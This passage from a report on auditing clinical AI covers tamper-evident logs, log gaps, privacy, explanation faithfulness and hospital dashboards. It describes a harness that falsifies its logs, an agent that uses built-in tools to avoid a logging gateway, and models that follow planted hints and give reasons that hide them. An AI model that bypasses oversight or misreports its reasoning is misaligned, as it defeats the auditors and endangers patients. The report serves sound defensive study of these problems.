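AI companies eventually shut down dated versions of their models. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company table that lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, about 16 months after the date in its name. According to OpenAI, developers can't use a model through the standard service after it shuts down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company told developers on June 2, 2026 that it would remove some older image models on December 1, about six months later. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires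 a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail.

Harm can take much longer than sixty days to come to light. In the NoteAssist scenario, the safety office noticed the late follow-ups only after several months. If the provider had retired the underlying model by then, the office could rerun the notes on the replacement but would learn only what the newer model does. When a provider announces a retirement, a deployer should therefore replay any disputed cases before the shutdown date and save the results.

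The old model may still exist after it closes to customers. According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models and may make past models available again. An investigator could ask for access, but the company would decide whether to grant it. The San Diego hospital is in a stronger position because it runs an open model on a machine it controls, so it can keep a copy of the weights for as long as it keeps the records.

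## Protecting records from alteration, gaps and misuse

The organisation that stores a record of bad advice is often one that people may blame for the harm. If an assistant told a parent to wait until morning and the baby ended up in hospital, the clinic and its vendor would both have a reason to want the record changed. Passwords and permissions keep most people out of the log, but a database administrator can usually still change it. Tamper-evident storage lets a reviewer detect such a change, though it can't prevent one.

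### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest or, informally, a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing even one letter produces a very different one. For a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's digest from the entry's content and the previous entry's digest:

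h(i) = H(e(i), h(i−1))

Here e(i) is the content of entry i, h(i−1) is the digest of the previous entry, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the open-source software by Ojewale and colleagues uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of that digest.

The invented case of the baby with a fever could produce the chain below. The digests are also invented and have four characters instead of the 64 usually used to write a SHA-256 digest.

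| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10:07, parent's question arrives | GENESIS | 4b7e |
| 2 | 02:10:12, assistant advises waiting until morning | 4b7e | c91a |
| 3 | Two days later, clinic adds the hospital admission | c91a | 08d3 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to say that the assistant told the parent to go to hospital at once. A reviewer who recalculates the digest from the new text and 4b7e gets 72f5, which doesn't match the stored c91a. The employee could store 72f5 instead, but entry 3 still lists c91a as the previous digest. If the employee changes that too, entry 3 no longer produces its stored digest, 08d3. To remove every mismatch, the employee has to recalculate every digest from entry 2 to the end of the log.

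The hospital admission needs its own entry because adding it to entry 2 would change that entry's digest. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), which proposes a format for recording automated decisions, also requires information that arrives late to go into a new record that refers to the original.

### Lodging digests with an outside party

A computer can quickly recalculate a whole chain so that it has no mismatches. Only someone who already holds the old final digest, 08d3, could tell that the log has changed. The clinic therefore needs to regularly send its latest digest to a party it doesn't control, a practice called anchoring.

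Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the changes at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. They also created ten alternative histories, each branching from the original log at a different point. The chain exposed none of these, because each was internally consistent. When the researchers compared the histories with digests stored on a public blockchain, none matched.

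Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral service. A hospital and its vendor could name a timestamping service in their contract instead, which may be cheaper and simpler. Either way, the outside party receives only the digest, so it learns nothing about patients.

The clinic can still rewrite any entry it has added since it last lodged a digest, so more frequent digests give it less time to alter records undetected. If it lodges a digest every midnight and the family complains at 08:00, it has 16 hours after the complaint to alter the advice from 02:10. With hourly digests, it could no longer alter that advice undetected after about 03:00. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that lodging a digest on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

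Many systems use a Merkle tree to combine a batch of entries into one digest. The software hashes each entry, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that entry 2 belongs to a batch of four, the clinic supplies the entry, the digest of entry 1 and the combined digest of entries 3 and 4. A reviewer can calculate the root from these and compare it with the copy stored outside the clinic, without seeing the other patients' entries.

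These proofs stay short as the log grows. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured one at 448 bytes, the size of 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system that protects billions of website certificates, relies on such trees. However, Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree, so a root kept only on that computer offers little protection against its owner.

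### A valid log can still have gaps

These checks cover only entries that exist. If the software never wrote an entry for the 02:10 call, the chain would link the previous entry directly to the next one, and every digest would still match.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every such email. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, shows four sent from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

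Zhao also gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot reveal actions the agent left out of it. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, and its signatures, hash chains and outside digests are equally valid. A reviewer who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict on both, and a verdict that every email had approval would be false in the second.

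Such a claim is therefore much easier to disprove than to prove. One unapproved email refutes the firm's claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, a reviewer needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email. The same is true of a hospital's claim that a nurse reviews every red alert.

*Mandato* (2026), another design for logging AI agents' actions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, however, an auditor could confirm that nobody has removed an entry since the operator deposited a digest of it, but not that the software logged every event.

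### Putting the recorder outside the system

Zhao cites an experiment on harnesses by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. A harness is the program that runs an AI agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's log and made the harness falsify the log during coding tasks. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it did not reveal the falsification.

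The researchers kept a second log in separate software that relayed all traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods by revealing replies missing from the harness's log and invented sentences that appeared only there.

This was an easy test because the researchers had planted these falsehoods themselves. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparison before doing 84 runs with another company's model. They then altered copies of 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 altered copies and flagged none of the 84 originals.

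Gaps can also appear without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the message and asked for another, but it logged neither the message nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with unmodified software. If a clinical tool did the same, the rejected reply might contain a warning that the second reply left out, and nobody reading the log would know.

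Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of a second log. In another test, an AI examiner flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. A panel of three people, deciding by majority vote, did worse, flagging 37% of altered logs and 10% of unaltered ones.

The recorder should therefore be separate from the system it records, preferably under the control of a different team or company. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In a hospital, the intermediary software that Noori and colleagues suggest for MedLog could be the separate recorder, if the people responsible for the AI tool can't alter the stored records.

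The recorder also has to be the only route to the model. Dai and colleagues blocked every other network connection during the 84 runs. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that checks and logs an agent's actions. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for sensitive actions and never called the gateway.

A hospital can also look for gaps by comparing its log with any copies of the calls that the model's provider may keep, which the hospital can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the outside log exactly. If a model runs on a schedule, like the one in the Bern intensive care unit that made a prediction every five minutes, a missing entry is obvious from the timestamps alone.

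Outside logs can also miss problems. If the harness gives the model a false test result and writes it in its own log, an outside record of their conversation will contain it too. Dai and colleagues could catch this only because they also recorded whether each test program had reported success or failure. In a clinic, a recorder between the tool and the model would capture the model's reply but not what appeared on the nurse's screen. The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so detection rates could differ for clinical tools.

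### Limiting what the log reveals about people

A more complete log exposes more about the people it covers. It may hold a parent's worries about a baby, a transcript of a four-year-old talking about their feelings, or a list of the alerts a nurse ignored. Noori and colleagues warn that MedLog records can include traces of clinicians' behaviour as well as patients' identities, and call for the same safeguards as for personal health records.

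Behavioural data is easy to misread. The software in the tetanus pilot classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored", and clinicians ignored more alerts for patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have seemed redundant when a patient was already visibly getting worse. A manager who ranked staff by ignored alerts could penalise those who looked after the sickest patients. Staff who feared such a ranking might start to follow advice they doubted, which would be bad for patients and make the records misleading. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users.

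An outside recorder adds to the problem by creating a second copy. The outside log that Dai and colleagues used had to be about 8% larger than the logs it checked. Zhao recommends that a second recorder keep only the fields needed to test the claim. For many purposes, the time, an identifier and a digest of the model's reply would be enough to detect a missing or altered reply without storing its text.

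The main log can also hold references instead of content, like the pointers in the Bern records. With MedLog, even the advice can stay in the patient's health record. Storing a digest of the original value next to each pointer would reveal any later correction to the health record.

A digest doesn't always hide the value it was made from. A temperature between 35.0°C and 42.0°C, recorded to a tenth of a degree, has only 71 possible values, so anyone with the digest could hash them all and find the match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the value before hashing it and keeping that number somewhere safer than the log.

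Role-based access lets people see only what their jobs require. A nurse might see entries about her own patients, while the vendor sees error rates and model versions without names. A safety officer might open full records, but only for a particular incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues support this with software that encrypts each entry with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But the software derives the keys in each batch from one shared key, and anyone who obtains that key can open the whole batch.

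The system should also record who reads the log. Otherwise an employee could look up a neighbour's questions about dementia without anyone noticing. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging every export as a new event, which shows who inspected which evidence and when. The log's administrator, who has the widest access, shouldn't be able to edit these entries.

### Erasing content while keeping the chain

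Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so it might seem that a clinic has to choose between a trustworthy log and a patient's privacy. It can avoid this by keeping the content out of the chain:

1. The software encrypts the content with a key and stores the encrypted text separately.
2. It puts a digest of the encrypted text in the chain, along with a few plain details such as the time.
3. To erase the content, the clinic destroys the key. Nobody can read the text any more, but its digest hasn't changed, so the chain still verifies.

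Some designs delete the content and keep only its digest, as *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) proposes. Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted content after a set period, keeps the rest of the entry, and adds a new entry to record the deletion. A reviewer can then tell a routine deletion from one made the day after a complaint.

Destroying a key makes a record unreadable only if nobody can recreate the key. In the software by Bindschaedler and colleagues, anyone with the batch key can recreate the key to a single entry, so deleting the entry's key is not enough. A clinic would have to destroy the batch key, and it would lose other patients' entries in that batch unless it protected them with a new key first. A separate key for each patient would make it easier to erase one person's records.

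Copies also make deletion difficult. The clinic may have backups of the key, a vendor may hold an export, and the text may also be in a search index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that some databases for searching text by meaning keep deleted items in recoverable form, so an item may still exist even if a search no longer returns it.

Even after a successful erasure, the plain details can reveal, for example, that a father used a mental health chatbot at three in the morning. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law depends partly on such details and on the jurisdiction. Erasure also ends most investigations. In the fever case, the chain would still prove that the clinic's assistant handled a call at 02:10, but nobody could read the advice or replay the question.

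### How long to keep the details

There are good reasons to keep full records for years. Some harms take that long to appear, and rare faults may become visible only across many thousands of records. A family may have questions about a child's care long after the event. A nurse who followed bad advice may also need the record to prove what the advice was.

The case for early deletion is also strong. Once a clinic deletes a record, thieves can't steal it and managers can't find new uses for it. Family carers may be less willing to tell a chatbot that they are exhausted or angry if they expect it to keep their words indefinitely. Children have even less say over what is kept, and a remark made at age four could stay on file into adulthood. Detailed records also lose some of their value once the provider retires the model, because investigators can no longer replay the questions on it.

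Tiered retention is a compromise in which the deployer keeps a minimal record of every call for a long time but deletes the details sooner. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* estimates that a minimal record needs 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. Each record in the paper's format includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a record that was always minimal from one that has lost its details.

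The assistant's risk rating can be wrong, as in the fever case, so it would be safer to store every call in full for a fixed period, then erase the details of those with no complaint, incident or bad outcome. The law may set a minimum period, but the deployer should also consider how long harm takes to appear, which was two days in the fever case and several months in the NoteAssist example. With a fixed schedule, the clinic also decides what to delete before it knows which records would embarrass it.

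## What a recorded explanation reveals about the model's reasoning

A deployer's full record of a call often includes some explanation of the advice. In Nairobi, the explanation was a few words about a raised heart rate. Other systems store a page of reasoning, a chart of risk factors or a confidence figure. These come from different calculations, and some are much better evidence than others of why the model gave its answer.

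| Explanation | Where it comes from | Invented example for a sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The model generates it, as it does the answer | "Lactate and heart rate are both high" |
| Summary of hidden reasoning | A shortened version of longer reasoning that the provider withholds | "Weighed infection against dehydration" |
| Feature scores | Measurements of how the model's output depends on each input | Lactate +0.12, heart rate +0.09, age −0.01 |
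| Confidence figure | Text the model generates on request, or a calculation from token probabilities | 85 out of 100 |
| Cited sources | Documents from a search step, or the model's memory of its training data | The hospital's sepsis guideline |

Each token a model generates depends on the text before it, so a rationale can influence the answer only if the model generates the rationale first. A reviewer should therefore check the order of the two.

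Feature scores usually accompany simpler prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Two common methods for producing them are LIME and SHAP. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that LIME approximates a model's behaviour close to one case, while SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. In the table, the patient's estimated risk is 0.20 above average, and SHAP splits that 0.20 among lactate, heart rate and age. Unlike a rationale, these scores come from measuring how the model behaves. But a high score for lactate doesn't show what the model has learned about lactate. The model may have learned that doctors tend to order the test when they already suspect sepsis.

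A confidence figure is often just text the model generated in response to a prompt to rate its certainty out of 100. Software can also calculate one from token probabilities, but these measure how likely the model was to generate particular words, which is different from the chance that the diagnosis is right.

### Reasoning that providers withhold

Many current models generate long reasoning before the reply that the user sees. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is always a summary. A setting controls whether they receive the summary, and some models omit it by default. The response also carries a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the deployer's software sends back in later turns of the conversation.

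An upgrade can make a log less informative. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that the session logs Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his computer contained a 600-character signature and no reasoning text. He adds that Anthropic holds the key, and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

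OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* similarly explains that, for safety, users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the storage format, which has one field for summaries and another for encrypted content. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reports requesting summaries and receiving none. A blank summary field in the log therefore doesn't prove that the model answered without reasoning.

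The open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception, because anyone who runs them can read and store the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. A hospital could follow this advice and still keep the reasoning in a restricted log.

A summary can mislead a reviewer even if the reasoning behind it was faithful. Suppose the model in the fever case had noted the baby's age in one line of a long passage, and the summary dropped that line. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that the model had overlooked the age. Storing the encrypted copy as well makes sense, since the provider might later agree to decrypt it.

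### Removing reasons and planting hints

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues did this with three commercial models and 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quote from the question, before answering. The researchers then replaced one quote at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. If the model had relied on that detail, its answer might well change, but only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

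In another experiment, the researchers added a line to each question that suggested a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". They also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 questions posted on a medical forum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
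| Correct answers without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
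| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The hint results are more worrying for anyone who reads logs. It isn't absurd for a model to accept an answer the user presents as correct, but two of the models then gave medical reasons for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and chose the hinted option equally often (80%) whether or not it mentioned it. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions.

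A nurse might type "GP thinks it's viral" into a patient's notes. This hint is subtler than those in the experiment and could have a smaller effect. If it did sway the model, though, the recorded explanation might list only symptoms.

One kind of bias had little effect on the models. When the researchers gave them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% to 2% of the questions that followed.

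The removal results are harder to interpret. The researchers used the models' default settings and compared each altered question with a single original answer, so some of the changes in answers may be random. When ChatGPT had originally answered correctly, 5% of removals made the answer wrong, and when it had originally answered incorrectly, 31% made it right. Afolabi and colleagues take this difference as likely but not definitive evidence of unfaithful reasons. But ChatGPT had got only eight questions wrong, and its answers to those were probably less stable, so almost any alteration could have changed them.

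The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because raters see only the text. Physicians gave all three models nearly the same score for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10. Lay people found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, but physicians judged them the least accurate. A clear but inaccurate explanation may reassure a parent or family carer.

All three companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

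### Counting the concepts that mattered

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 questions of the same type to six models, five of them open-weight. Each model cited the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these from the question one at a time. Their score is:

faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / concepts cited

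The average was 23.3% of concepts, and individual models ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to about 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

One question was about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel at the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asked what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. It cited five concepts:

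| Cited concept | Was it a finding in the case? | Did removal change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Dysmorphic features at birth | Yes | No |
| Heart anomalies | Yes | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Yes | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No, it was the model's diagnosis | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | No, it was the model's answer | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. But the last two concepts are conclusions, and it is hard to see what the researchers could have removed from the case to test them. If only the findings count, the score is 1/3.

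This answer was also unstable. The researchers reworded the question in three ways meant to keep every clinical detail, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of them, even though it had rated its confidence at 85 out of 100. So when the answer changes after a removal, that may show only that the model was close to undecided.

That could also explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Scores averaged 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, and they were lower when a model gave the same answer every time. The researchers suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that removing one detail rarely changes the answer when a model strongly favors it. If so, the score partly measures how easily a model's answer changes, and a hospital that used it to choose a model could end up with a less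 reliable one.

Pairs of different models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but they shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited. Bolla and colleagues warn that two models with the same answer don't necessarily corroborate each other. However, much of the low overlap may come from wording, because a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs.

### When several findings each suffice

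Suppose a monitoring tool alerts a nurse when a patient's oxygen level is low or their heart rate is high. One patient has both problems, and the tool accurately cites both. If a tester removes either finding, the other still sets off the alert, so the explanation scores 0/2, the lowest possible score, even though it is perfectly faithful. Shapley values handle this case better because they give each finding half the credit.

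The same thing can happen in exam questions. Afolabi and colleagues give the example of a six-month-old boy with silver hair and repeated infections. They redacted the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. If the model's answer stayed the same, that would be no evidence that it had ignored the redacted words. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out more generally that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats other information.

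Redundancy seems to be common in models' reasoning. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a redundancy measure of 0.58 on easy questions and 0.34 on hard ones. This fits the lower scores that Bolla and colleagues found on easy questions.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by removing sentences from the model's own reasoning and leaving the question intact. On 486 medical questions, removing any one step from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. They argue that redundant reasoning does not generally explain such low rates. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, they reason, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so the share of removals that change the answer is at most 1/k. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews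 were positive, that share was 0.1%. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider implausible.

This argument doesn't work. If 0.1% is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000. The nurse's alert also shows that two routes are enough to reduce the share to zero.

The paper's measurements are more useful than its argument. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a reasoning step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, so models can produce reasoning in which most steps affect the answer. On medical questions, it did so only 24% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of the medical questions with a single letter, which left no reasoning to test.

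Testers can reduce the ambiguity by removing both cited findings at once. If the nurse's alert disappears only when both are gone, the explanation was accurate and either finding alone was enough to trigger the alert. If the alert still appears without them, the explanation left out something that was enough to cause it.

They can also do the opposite and keep only the cited findings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for this test, called sufficiency:

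sufficiency gap = s(full input) − s(cited evidence only)

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. If the score is 0.90 on the full case and 0.86 on the cited findings alone, the gap is only 0.04, so those findings were nearly enough to produce the original score. The gap would also be small for a model that gives the same answer whatever the input, so it helps to run both tests. Many commercial services don't provide these scores, but a tester can instead use the share of repeated runs that produce the original answer.

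### The dispute over stated reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) isn't enough to explain its answer unless someone verifies it. The paper sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound.

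The best evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its reasoning comes from studies that looked inside models, which avoid the problems of removal tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. When a prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4, the model produced a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

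Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely because current models are designed to run many calculations in parallel, and a single line of text can describe only some of them. They also worry about how people use this text. In 14 of the 35 medical AI papers they sampled, researchers treated it as an account of the model's internal computation and built methods or safety arguments on it.

One objection is that people also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it.

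In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test, which counts reasoning as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. They argue that any explanation compresses a complex process, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. By the hint test, at least 80% of the reasoning from three small models was unfaithful. But when they replaced reasoning that failed the test with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning had some influence on the answer.

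Their most persuasive experiment separates the effect of the hint from the effect of the reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had produced after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the original question without the hint:

indirect effect = p(question, reasoning after the hint) − p(question, original reasoning)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the difference would be about zero. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the difference was clearly nonzero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint had evidently shaped the reasoning, which helped shape the answer.

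The researchers also generated many explanations per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, this rate reached nearly 90% for one small model when the hint was a professor's opinion, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an answer, extra attempts barely raised the rate for these models. An automated judge decided what counted as a mention, and it was often wrong. When the researchers repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions.

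The two papers define "faithful" differently, which explains part of their disagreement. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose every important cause, while Zaman and Srivastava accept it as faithful if its content helped to produce the answer. The papers still agree more than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful.

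For someone investigating bad advice, whether a rationale discloses what influenced the model matters more than whether it helped produce the answer. If a model followed the nurse's note about the GP's opinion but its rationale listed only symptoms, a reviewer would look in the wrong place, even if that rationale had helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right, however, that an omission proves little. If a rationale doesn't mention the GP's opinion, that isn't evidence that the opinion influenced the model, or that it didn't.

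### Finding errors in visible reasoning

An unfaithful rationale can still expose a mistake. If the fever assistant had written that the baby was four months old, a reviewer would have seen at once that something was wrong, whatever had produced the advice. An error in the reasoning is a good reason to check the advice, but it doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the right final answer.

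The length and content of a recorded rationale may help reviewers decide what to check first. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of them, including GPT-4o, which lost 3.5 points. In the models examined more closely, scores fell more when the reasoning was longer and less when it covered more of the medical concepts in the original note. A long rationale that has little to do with the patient's notes therefore deserves a closer look. These are averages from models that are now old, and a short rationale that stays close to the notes can also be wrong.

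Basu and Chakraborty tested whether models with more faithful reasoning are also better at detecting errors. Across 11 models, the correlation was 0.44, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.66 when they multiplied each model's faithfulness score by the share of cases in which the model resisted a misleading user. They tested this combined score on the same 11 models and recommend checking it on more. The result also concerns errors detected by models, so it doesn't show that a nurse would catch more errors by reading the rationale.

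### Changing one element of a recorded input

If the log holds the full input, an investigator can change one element, rerun the model and check whether the advice changes. This test is better evidence of what the advice depends on than the recorded rationale, which is only another output of the same model.

In the fever case, the investigator could run several versions of the parent's question 50 times each, if the model is still available. The case and the results below are invented.

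| Version of the input | Runs that advised waiting until morning |
|---|---|
| Original record | 46 of 50 |
| Same facts in different words | 45 of 50 |
| Age changed from 10 weeks to 5 months | 47 of 50 |
| Temperature changed from 38.2°C to 39.2°C | 6 of 50 |
| Retrieved passage replaced with the one for babies under three months | 4 of 50 |

The reworded version shows how much the advice varies when nothing important has changed. Compared with that variation, the baby's age made no visible difference, while the temperature and the passage made a large one. The assistant probably applied the 39°C threshold from the wrong passage and ignored the baby's age. If its rationale had listed the age as a factor, these results would be strong evidence against the rationale.

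Replacing a detail with another realistic value is usually better than deleting it. A question that mentions a baby's fever but not the temperature is odd, and the model may react to the gap. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about edited reasoning, which may be unlike anything the model would generate itself. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a test set that avoids gaps by using 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis, so the tester knows in advance that the answer should change.

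These tests can miss a finding's influence when another finding is enough to produce the same output, so the investigator should change the two together as well as separately. Jiang and colleagues caution that a changed output doesn't by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful. In the table, the temperature clearly mattered, but a rationale that cited only the temperature would have omitted the passage that set the threshold at 39°C.

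MedLog's minimal version leaves out the input, which would make these tests impossible. A deployer short of storage should generally prioritize the full input over a long rationale.

Altering part of a long conversation and rerunning it can be harder if the provider encrypts the model's reasoning. Anthropic has told some customers that requests to certain models will fail if anything before a stored block of reasoning has changed. The investigator can leave those blocks out, but then the model also loses its earlier reasoning, so the test changes two things at once. To isolate the effect of the alteration, the investigator can also run the original conversation without the blocks and compare the two results.

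## Hospital dashboards and what they have detected

Replaying one recorded question can help explain one piece of advice, but a hospital has to compare many decision records to learn whether a tool works worse at night, for women, or after last month's update. A dashboard displays the results. Many AI tools get no such monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

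### Six common indicators

Most dashboard indicators are rates, so they depend on what the hospital divides by.

| Indicator | Suitable denominator | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Everyone with access to the tool | A few heavy users can produce most of the activity |
| Alert rate | Hours of patient monitoring | A rule that silences repeat alerts lowers the rate without improving the model |
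| Override rate | Alerts that a caregiver saw and could answer | A low rate may mean good advice, or staff who accept everything |
| Accuracy | Cases with a known outcome | A warning that prevented harm can look like a false alarm |
| Calibration | Cases with a prediction and a known outcome | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| Gap between groups | Cases with a known outcome in each group | Small groups produce large gaps by chance |

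Scout, a language model tool at Duke University's hospitals, shows how usage figures can mislead. It answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record, with citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The fifth of users who ran the most tasks per active day accounted for 59% of all tasks, so the total could rise while most staff barely used the tool. The adoption rate also depends on who counts as a potential user. By August 6, 2026, 77.9% of the clinicians who had finished the required training had tried Scout, but they made up only about 25% of the 8,306 eligible accounts.

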